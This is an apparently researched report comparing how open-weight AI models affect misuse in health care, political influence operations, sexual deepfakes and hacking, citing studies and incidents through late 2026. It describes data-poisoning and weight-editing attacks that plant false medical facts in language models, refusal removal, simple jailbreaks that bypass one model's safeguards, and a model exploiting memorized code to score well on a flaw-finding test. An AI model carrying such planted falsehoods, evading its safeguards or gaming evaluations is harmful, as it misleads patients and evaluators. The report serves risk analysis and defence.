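Llama 4 did worst, with 66 failures out of 90, but Gemini, Copilot and Grok each failed between 54 and 60 times. Copilot and ChatGPT both run OpenAI models of the GPT-5 generation, yet Copilot failed 60 times and ChatGPT never did. A company's choices about safeguards therefore seem to matter at least as much as whether the weights are public. Safeguards can also weaken over time, as Copilot had refused every direct request in a similar test in 2023.

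Someone who wants a batch of false articles could get them from a closed service with weak safeguards. Openness matters more to someone who wants to run a disinformation chatbot for months, because no company can shut down a private copy.

Generative models can produce health misinformation quickly. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers generated 102 disinformation articles in 65 minutes. In another, 697 people more often believed false tweets written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, than false tweets written by humans. Neither experiment measured what people did about their health afterwards. Baydili and colleagues found very little evidence connecting AI-generated misinformation with lasting changes in behaviour or with harm to patients. The lack of evidence is mildly reassuring, but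 it is also a gap in the research, because patients who skip a treatment seldom report which article prompted the decision.

### Impersonated doctors

Sellers already use fake doctors to advertise health products. The security company Bitdefender found more than 1,000 deepfake health videos on Meta's platforms between March and May 2024, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*. The videos promoted over 40 supplements to people with conditions such as diabetes and joint pain. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact also traced networks of TikTok and Instagram accounts that used the faces of real academics and clinicians. In one case, sellers used the likeness of Professor David Taylor-Robinson to advertise menopause supplements, even though he specialises in child health.

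A count of videos doesn't show how many people bought the products or which software the sellers used. An open model probably helps sellers that closed video and voice services have turned away. But these sellers still need adverts and social media accounts, which platforms can remove no matter what software made the video.

It is also uncertain how much more likely people are to believe a false claim when a deepfake video presents it. Baydili and colleagues cite an experiment on cancer prevention in which people who saw a deepfake video held more false beliefs than people who read the same kind of misinformation as text. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for participants' prior beliefs.

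### Insurance fraud

The largest recorded case concerns Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 324 Defendants Charged* (2025), published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, describes charges against five people over a $703 million scheme. The defendants allegedly used AI to fake recordings of patients agreeing to receive medical products. Medicare and the private plans attached to it paid out about $418 million. These are allegations, and the charges do not identify the AI tool, so they do not show whether an open model was involved.

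Another scheme in the same round of charges suggests that a lack of fake voices is not the main limit on fraud. Its organisers allegedly bought medical supply companies and used the stolen identities of more than a million Americans to submit 10.6 billion dollars in false claims. CMS does not attribute any of this to generative AI. Analysts noticed the unusual billing, and Medicare blocked all but about 41 million dollars of the roughly 4.45 billion it was due to pay. Checks of this kind work equally well whether the fraud uses open models, closed models or no AI. *AI is making health insurance fraud faster, cheaper and harder to detect* (Recamara, 2026) reports that health insurers are also strengthening their AI defences against synthetic claims.

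### Fabricated scans

Radiologists are poor at recognising synthetic X-rays. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study of 17 radiologists in six countries and 264 images, half of them synthetic. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed that images made with ChatGPT were AI-generated. Once they knew that some images were fake, they classified 75% correctly, and experience made no difference to their accuracy.

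Four radiologists did worse in a larger test. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed 320 real X-rays of diseased chests with 1,280 synthetic ones. The radiologists caught 45.0% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 7.6% of the real images. They caught only 34.0% of the fakes that the image model had made from a real, healthy X-ray.

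These detection rates would be useless for routine screening. If one scan in 10,000 were fake, radiologists with the same success rate would raise about 760 false alarms for every 10,000 scans and would still miss the fake more than half the time.

Fraudsters can make such images without open weights, since both models in the study by Wang and colleagues were closed. The RSNA study also included chest X-rays from RoentGen, an open-source model from Stanford. Radiologists classified 70% of that set correctly, slightly less than for the ChatGPT images, but the two sets showed different parts of the body, so the difference may not be due to the models.

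How criminals would use the images is still mostly conjecture. Mickael Tordjman, who led the RSNA study, suggests that someone could fake a fracture for a lawsuit, or that hackers could insert fake scans into hospital records. The hackers would first have to break into the hospital's network, and a better image model does not make that easier. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* argues more generally that the medical profession has worried about patients seeing fake doctors but has neglected the risk of doctors receiving fake evidence.

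One proposed defence is for scanners to attach a cryptographic signature, a code that later reveals any change, to each image when they take it. Unlike a hidden mark in a synthetic image, a signature on the real scan works no matter what software made the fake, open or closed.

### Tampered medical models

A criminal could also corrupt the model that doctors consult. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated this by replacing a small part of The Pile, a public dataset used to train language models, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, even when only 0.001% of the tokens had been replaced. In a dataset of 550 billion tokens, that share would be 5.5 million.

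*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a modest 4.8% increase in harmful answers from corrupted models. More troublingly, these models did as well as uncorrupted ones on the usual medical tests, so a hospital that chose its model by test scores would have had no warning.

An outsider can alter a finished model only with access to its weights. If the weights are open, someone could download a respected medical model, plant false medical facts in it and post the new version under a similar name. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false medical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, and the model still performed well on other biomedical tasks. They checked the result with 1,025 false facts. Corrupted training data is a danger with or without open weights, because developers of closed models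 also train them on text from the web.

Of the deliberate misuses in health care, open weights matter most for passing off a tampered model as genuine. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* found that both open and proprietary models were vulnerable to manipulation. But a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model changes only their own variant. They would have to break into the developer's systems to corrupt the version everyone else uses.

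Hospitals can reduce the danger by downloading models only from the original developer and comparing the files' digital fingerprint with the published one. A match proves that nobody has altered the copy, but the original may still have been trained on corrupted data. To detect the effects of such data, Alber and colleagues checked models' answers against a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about one warning in five was a false alarm. A hospital could run it on answers from open or closed models.

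### Medical use without supervision

A model that nobody has tampered with can still harm patients if a clinic trusts it too much. Google's MedGemma is a family of open models for medical text and images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a version with 4 billion parameters that reads both, and a text-only version with 27 billion. Both did well on medical question sets compared with open models of similar size. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later update. Google offers MedGemma as a starting point that developers should test and adapt before any clinical use, but it cannot see whether they do so once they have the files.

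High average scores can hide dangerous mistakes. Baydili and colleagues describe a test in which Google's closed Gemini gave correct referral advice in 90.0% of its answers about suspected mouth cancer, but did not recommend a professional examination in two high-risk cases. In another study, DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, answered only five of 12 common questions about hair loss and confused two conditions that need different treatment. Both open and closed models make errors, and patients can misuse either without supervision. In a survey of 400 cancer patients and relatives, 24% had used generative AI for information about cancer, and 69% of those users had not told their doctors.

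Hospitals in China have adopted DeepSeek's models on a large scale and run them on their own machines. They did so on limited evidence. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* cites a review of 519 studies of language models in health care, only 5% of which used real patient data.

China has published guidelines for registering and reviewing AI medical devices. According to *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, two groups of legal, ethical and technical experts issued a consensus statement in March 2025 on the use of DeepSeek in hospitals. The statement covers accuracy, privacy and risk control, but expert advice is a weaker check than requiring hospitals to get approval for the model before using it to treat patients.

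In the United States and the European Union, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The developer of a general-purpose model usually claims no such purpose. A hospital that downloads the model may be the first to give it a medical purpose, leaving its own staff to do much of the checking. A large teaching hospital may be able to do this well, but a small clinic probably can't. With a downloaded model, the clinic also has no supplier watching for errors across many customers.

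### Keeping patient data in the hospital

Hospitals run open models locally mainly because patient records can then stay in the building. In *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology bridges the gap*, Chang, Xu and Wei (2025), neurosurgeons at a Beijing hospital, name privacy and cost among the main obstacles to using language models in medicine and argue that DeepSeek's open models help with both. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* calls proprietary models' dependence on outside servers a core barrier to clinical use, because many hospitals must keep medical data on site.

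A hospital that runs DeepSeek's open weights offline sends the company no data, which makes the open model safer in this respect than DeepSeek's own app. *DeepSeek in Healthcare* reports that Italy's data protection authority blocked the app over its handling of personal data, and that security researchers found exposed chat histories within minutes.

Running an open model locally does not guarantee privacy. A badly protected hospital server can also leak records, and the hospital has to decide which staff may see which records. Some providers of closed models accept contractual limits on how they handle patient data. But *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* warns that clinicians paste patient information into consumer chatbots outside their hospital's control. A good local model would give them less reason to do so.

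A hospital that runs its own copy can also keep using the exact version it has tested, whereas a hosted service may change suddenly, as Copilot's safeguards did between 2023 and 2025. But any flaw in the tested version remains until the hospital replaces it.

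## What have open models changed in political manipulation?

A government can run an open model on its own machines without revealing its activity to outside companies. This privacy is useful for a covert influence operation, in which a government tries to influence another country's voters without admitting it. Such an operation has to produce content, make it persuasive and get people to see it. Open weights have helped most with producing content. Experiments suggest that they could also help with persuasion, but they do much less to bring in an audience, which is usually the hardest part.

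### Why run a private model?

No AI company can watch a propagandist who runs a downloaded model, expose the operation or cut off access a week before the vote.

An operator with a private copy of a model can also change the political slant of its output. John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs a Russian network of fake news sites called CopyCop, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained that there were no very good models for amplifying Russian news. He also said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning Western models.

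This kind of manipulation doesn't need a powerful model. Recorded Future, a security company, thinks CopyCop used altered versions of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, about 1/350 the size of Kimi K3. A model that small can run on a laptop, which avoids the expense that keeps most people from running the largest models. Withholding a leading model in 2026 would not have stopped CopyCop from using Llama 3, because Meta had published it two years earlier.

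### What CopyCop published

CopyCop set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. Of these, 94 targeted Germany's federal election, and at least 141 of the others posed as French news outlets. The network also imitated American local newspapers, a movement for Albertan independence and a fact-checking organisation that published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The network had never used those three languages before, and a language model probably made them easy to add.

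Most of the articles were real news stories that a model had rewritten, often with a pro-Russian slant. These rewrites made each site look like a working newspaper. The network mixed in fabricated stories about politicians, supported by forged documents or deepfake videos of supposed whistle-blowers. One of these stories accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, of paying journalists to portray Donald Trump negatively.

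The evidence that CopyCop ran its own model is strong, though Recorded Future had to infer which version it used. Some articles still contained stray remarks from the chatbot, including one that gave its knowledge cutoff as January 2023, close to that of one of Meta's small Llama models. Dougan told French media that he did not rely on commercial AI services, and *The Washington Post* and the US Treasury have reported that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, paid for his servers.

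The evidence of its reach is more mixed. Recorded Future calls the network's impact significant compared with other Russian operations, and reports that its targeted stories regularly attract real engagement. But pro-Russian influencers helped spread those stories, and the mass-produced articles seem to have found few readers. Recorded Future (2024) had counted more than 1,000 invented journalists across 120 of the network's earlier sites. Yet Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) found that the new AI-written material had received little or no amplification on social media by early June 2024. Humans had probably written the targeted stories.

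The pattern was similar in 2025. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried CopyCop's own fabrications or received a mention on social media. The other 29 were republishing rewritten news. The network's model gave it almost unlimited filler, which helps make a fake newspaper look real, but few people read unfamiliar newspapers.

The private model also made embarrassing mistakes. A fabricated exclusive about Russian plans to attack Ukraine ended with the words "Please note that this rewrite aims to provide a clear and concise summary". Recorded Future suspects that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, so using a private model may have lowered the quality of CopyCop's articles.

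### Operations that used closed services

Propagandists have used closed models too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories. They offered the stories to small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Some legitimate outlets published the work. This was arguably a better plan than CopyCop's because real newspapers already have readers.

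*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that all three countries have used ChatGPT, Claude and similar tools to plan propaganda campaigns. US officials feared that the three countries would use the same methods in the November 2026 midterms, but in October it was not clear that they were doing so.

OpenAI could detect and stop the Iranian operation because it could see the accounts being used. Nobody could see CopyCop's activity in the same way, so researchers had to rely on website registrations, stray chatbot remarks and Dougan's own public statements. Because a more careful operator would have left less evidence, counting the known cases can't show whether propagandists prefer open or closed models.

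### How persuasive can a small open model be?

A conversation tends to be more persuasive than articles like those CopyCop published. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Most discussed a political issue with one of 19 open and closed models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a 200-word message written by the same model.

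The researchers also tried to make open models more persuasive. They trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. At each turn, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the Llama model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the open models to imitate the most successful past conversations made no significant difference.

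A propagandist would find this hard to copy. The second model was a version of the closed GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with people who had stated their opinions. One of today's open models could probably replace GPT-4o, but the operator would still need to know whose minds had changed and by how much.

Tailoring the argument to the individual increased persuasion by less than a point, so fears about AI-driven microtargeting look exaggerated. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would worry a company with a reputation to protect but probably wouldn't deter CopyCop.

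A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared leading closed models with several groups of people. The table shows the effects in points on the same kind of scale, relative to a conversation about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
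| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The models seem to have beaten the debaters by writing more, and faster. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

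The study tested no open-weight models. But open models can also produce claims quickly, and the best ones of late 2026 are more capable overall than GPT-4o, one of the closed models in the study. They would probably do well against human persuaders too.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The models had also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers, but that effect was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. A campaign using such conversations to win an election would have to hold them shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

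### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers in these experiments paid people to discuss politics, which a propagandist can't usually do. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a more natural situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups.

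For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end, one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

Velez and colleagues treated support for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which was within the margin of error, while one open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

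After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the covert chatbot's users, even though the researchers paid them to hold at least ten conversations a week and had chosen a subject they expected to come up easily. The researchers then added economic news and topic suggestions to the site for all participants, but the subject still never came up for 40% of the covert group.

Low exposure explains only part of the difference, as a passing remark also seems to persuade much less than a sustained argument. On a finer scale of attitudes, the covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. If the whole covert effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect.

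The researchers measured the 21-point effect immediately after the conversation. If it faded as quickly as the effects in the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about three points would be left after several months.

The chatbot ran partly on DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that a covert operator could download, and partly on the closed Claude Sonnet 5. But an operator would have more trouble attracting users than the researchers did, because few people adopt an unfamiliar chatbot unless they are paid to. Even established chatbots play a small part in how people learn about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of US adults had used one for information about the 2026 election. Records of chatbot use suggest that most political questions are factual, such as when the election takes place.

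### How a fake video reached its audience

The 2026 midterms offered an example of how a fabrication spreads. On 20 October, a recently created X account with few followers posted two fake videos accusing a Democratic Senate candidate of misconduct. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that a network of 15 apparent bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and others passed it on. One video had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours.

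Researchers attributed the videos to Storm-1516, which Recorded Future treats as another name for CopyCop. The group typically films real actors and uses AI to swap their faces. NPR does not identify the software, so the case doesn't show whether the group used an open-weight model. It does suggest that the operation depended on influencers who already had an audience.

Closed AI services then helped to spread the claim about the candidate, James Talarico of Texas. By the next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating it to people who asked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. When a story is only hours old, a chatbot may find the fabrication online but no reliable report that contradicts it. Whoever planted the story then benefits from the trust people place in a well-known company's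 chatbot.

Javaid (2026) notes in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Talarico won the race, but the videos may still have lost him votes without changing the outcome. Changing minds isn't always the aim, either. Lisa Kaplan, whose company Alethea tracked the videos, told NPR that posts late in a campaign are meant more to stir up anger or fear and so affect turnout. The persuasion experiments measured opinions, so they can't rule out an effect on turnout.

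US intelligence concluded that Russia was also behind deepfakes of celebrities telling Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026). The same Russian groups had targeted elections in France and Germany earlier in the year.

Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that American campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on these ads as in 2024, and that Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of them. Republicans then lost both chambers of Congress. Too many things affect an election for this to prove that the ads failed, but it gives little reason to think they were decisive. Campaigns that advertise openly also have little need to hide from an AI company, so the growth in these ads is weak evidence of what open models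 have changed.

### Why labels are hard to enforce

Many proposals for protecting voters would require labels on AI-generated content. But someone running a local copy of an open model can leave out the marks a hosting company would add, and Tse and colleagues point out that altering the model's weights can remove any mark the developer built into them.

A law could still require developers to build in such marks, and most honest users would leave them in place. But a missing mark would not prove that a video was real. It might even help a propagandist, because people who expect fakes to carry a label could trust an unlabeled fake more.

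Detecting unmarked content is also difficult. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

Labels may also do little good even when they stay attached. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which telling people that AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive. This makes sense for an argument, which can be just as convincing whoever wrote it. A label should matter more on a deepfake, because the viewer needs to know whether the event it shows happened.

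The United States has no federal law on AI in elections, and Franz and Ridout (2026) explain in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads in the midterms carried no disclosure because state laws differ so much. Open weights were not the main reason. Legislators could close this legal gap for registered campaigns, which can be identified and located, but they would have much less control over a server in Moscow.

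Campaigns could instead sign their genuine videos cryptographically, as some have proposed for hospital scans. A missing signature would expose a fake campaign speech but not a fake secret recording, because nobody would expect the candidate to have signed a real one.

### Old tricks and invented people

Many experts expected 2024 to be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026). Sceptics argue that older methods worked just as well that year. A propagandist can deceive people with a misleading caption, a selectively edited clip or an actor reading a script, and needs influential people to spread the result with or without AI. Storm-1516's activity in 2024 fits this account. One of its staged videos purported to show someone tearing up ballots for Trump. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," Darren Linvill,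 who studies such operations at Clemson University, told NPR. He thinks the operations work mainly by reinforcing what people already believe.

Rumours of fraud in the 2026 midterms also needed little technology. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts that presented real power cuts and machine faults as a plot against Republican voters. Many of the rumours came from accounts and communities that had pushed similar claims about earlier elections. The rumours faded after Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

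The argument for taking AI more seriously is that it could run coordinated personas, large numbers of invented people who hold conversations and appear to agree with one another. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 of them and each has 20 conversations a day. At 14 minutes per conversation, the median in the 2026 persuasion study, human staff would need about 4,700 hours a day, or almost 600 people working eight-hour shifts. A model could do the writing for a small fraction of the cost. The personas could make an unusual opinion look common, or spend months befriending people before mentioning politics.

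Open weights could greatly help such an operation avoid detection. A company hosting the model might notice one customer writing as 1,000 different people, but nobody else would see this if the model ran on a private server. Constant rewriting could also help posts spread. In Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer, points out that propagandists can keep tweaking a post until some versions get past moderation.

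The personas would still need accounts that survive a platform's checks, and real people willing to talk to them. Hackenburg and colleagues mention reports that covert operations already use AI for two-way conversations, but they doubt that many people would keep up a long conversation outside a paid study. In the Talarico case, the bots shared the video immediately, but the operation still turned to accounts with large followings.

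The evidence so far favours the sceptics. But it comes from operations that were detected, and a network of personas run patiently on a private model would be harder to detect than a website that publishes stray chatbot output. Social media platforms have the best chance of finding such a network, because they can look for accounts that act together no matter which model writes their posts. Government intelligence about who is behind the accounts would help them. People interviewed for *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said this exchange was weakening in the United States before the midterms.

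## How do these domains compare with hacking and sexual deepfakes?

In biology, health care and politics, researchers can seldom show that open weights have made real misuse worse. Sexual deepfakes are the clearest case of open weights making misuse worse. Hacking falls in between, because researchers can measure how well an open model attacks a test system but find it very hard to trace a real attack to a particular model.

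### Sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a computer-made image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. It can do harm without a laboratory or a large audience. Open image models that can make such images have been available since 2022 and run on a good home computer.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute counted almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models, each fine-tuned to depict a particular real person. Of these, 96% depicted women, some of them celebrities and others Instagram users with small followings. People had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since November 2022.

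Downloads don't measure how many images people made, because one copy might produce thousands or none. Some of the variants may have had harmless purposes, although many of their makers signalled that they were for sexual images. But the count leaves out variants that people kept private.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse imagery, has recorded a sharp rise in AI-generated material. In 2023 it found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month, and its analysts judged that nearly 3,000 broke UK law. In 2025 it found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos, up from 13 the year before. Better video models probably explain much of that jump. The IWF's totals do not identify the software used to make each file, but the charity warned in 2023 that offenders could legally download everything they needed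 and then work offline undetected.

Closed services have also failed badly. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its closed chatbot, Grok, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children. After a public outcry, the company restricted the feature for everyone, which nobody can do with an open image model. In May 2025, Civitai, the site that hosted most of the variants in the Oxford study, banned models of real people. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face.

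Nudification apps, which the European Union banned in December 2026, make sexual deepfakes possible for people who would never install an image model. But an app needs customers and a way to take payment, so the authorities have a business to pursue. They have far fewer leads when one person runs a private copy of a model at home.

### Kimi K3 against a simulated network

Hacking is the field where researchers can best measure what open models can do. On 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot AI was due to publish Kimi K3's weights, the British and American government institutes released a joint assessment of the model. The assessment used two main tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

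One test was ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser. It gives a model credit for each stage of turning a flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% but never reached the last stage, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models reached that stage for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other test was the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used to measure how far open models trail closed ones. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven out of ten.

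The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended business network on its own, if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks are often harder to attack than the simulated one used in the test. That network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route through it.

The gap in scores also understates the practical difference open weights make. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks, so a member of the public could expect much the same help from it as the testers received.

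### GLM-5.3

The next large advance came within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It withheld the weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison with Claude Mythos 5, the Anthropic model that only vetted organisations can use:

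| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Given four more hours, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks, while Mythos 5 completed another 66.

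Anthropic published its own analysis on 29 September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but withheld from public release because of its hacking ability. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, they succeeded about 12% and 14% of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

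Fasano and colleagues also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The difference matters mainly for casual attackers, since determined ones can remove a downloaded model's refusals anyway.

Anthropic has a commercial interest here, since it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's position with that of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wants more open American models. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips.

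Other testers support Anthropic's view of what the model can do. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking on 17 September. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute rated its ability to develop attack code at more than double its predecessor's. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. It refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) adds that it still trailed the leading models.

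Irregular also found a reason to be careful with such scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a separate test in which the firm planted flaws in well-known open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, GLM-5.3 had used code memorized from training. The memorized code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already worked out.

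Tests with planted flaws may exaggerate how many unknown flaws a model could discover. A model that remembers the original program can spot what the testers changed, but that would not help it find a real flaw that was already in the original. This problem affects the simulated attacks less because they require a long series of steps.

There is strong evidence that GLM-5.3 is a capable hacking model. Anthropic also claims that the model's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious people can do. That is harder to test, because it depends on how many of them use the model and what they could already do without it.

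### Lambert's reply and "Black October"

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, responded to the warnings in early October. GLM-5.3's weights had then been public for more than a month, and he saw "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but no sudden leap in danger. Blanco also found no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 as of 6 October.

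This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, because people would have noticed if an open model had brought down banks or power grids, even without knowing which model was responsible. It is much weaker evidence against a modest rise in crime, because victims may take months to discover a break-in, and attackers who run a private copy leave no company log connecting them to the model.

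Later that month, security researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to his argument in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but admitted he was nervous, and he accepted that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the software industry would have to change how it works at great expense. He also noted reports that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

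Disclosing a flaw does not mean that anyone has exploited it, and the system is working when defenders find a flaw first and repair it in time. But attackers can use the published repair to locate the flaw and then target anyone who is slow to install it. Lambert also mentions a suspected theft of billions from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but thefts from such exchanges were common long before these models existed.

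Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to find a serious flaw in the Firefox browser. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to get people to visit a website that exploits it. This is an obstacle, but criminals have a lot of experience luring people to such sites.

In November, Lopez Conte warned in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (2026) that open-source AI was spreading among malicious groups faster than governments were responding. Wider use would make serious attacks more likely, but we cannot infer from it how many of those groups have achieved anything new. Lambert's original claim therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. GLM-5.3 has not caused a collapse, but its role in October's turbulence is unknown.

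### The five domains compared

The table below puts these two fields beside biotechnology, health care and politics. Its entries are judgements based on evidence of very uneven quality.

| Domain | Recorded misuse | Worst plausible harm | What still stands in the way | How fast defenders can respond | How much openness matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual imagery | Very common | Lasting harm to a great many individuals | Very little | Slowly, and usually after the harm | A great deal |
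| Hacking | Common, but hard to trace to a model | Long failures of hospitals, power or payments | Access to the target and its defenders | From hours to years | A lot, for a limited time |
| Politics | Common, mostly with small audiences | A close election decided by deception | Finding an audience | Within days, which may be too late | Somewhat, mainly for secrecy |
| Health care | Some, mostly fraud and false advertising | Many patients harmed by one corrupted model | Checks by insurers, platforms and hospitals | From days to months | Little for fraud, more for tampering |
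| Biotechnology | No known attack | An epidemic that kills millions | Laboratory skill, materials and intent | From months to years | Unknown, possibly a great deal |

The importance of openness is clearest for sexual deepfakes, because once the model has made the image, the user only has to send it to the victim's classmate or employer. A website can delete its copy within hours of a complaint, but by then people the victim knows may have seen it, and other copies may reappear for years.

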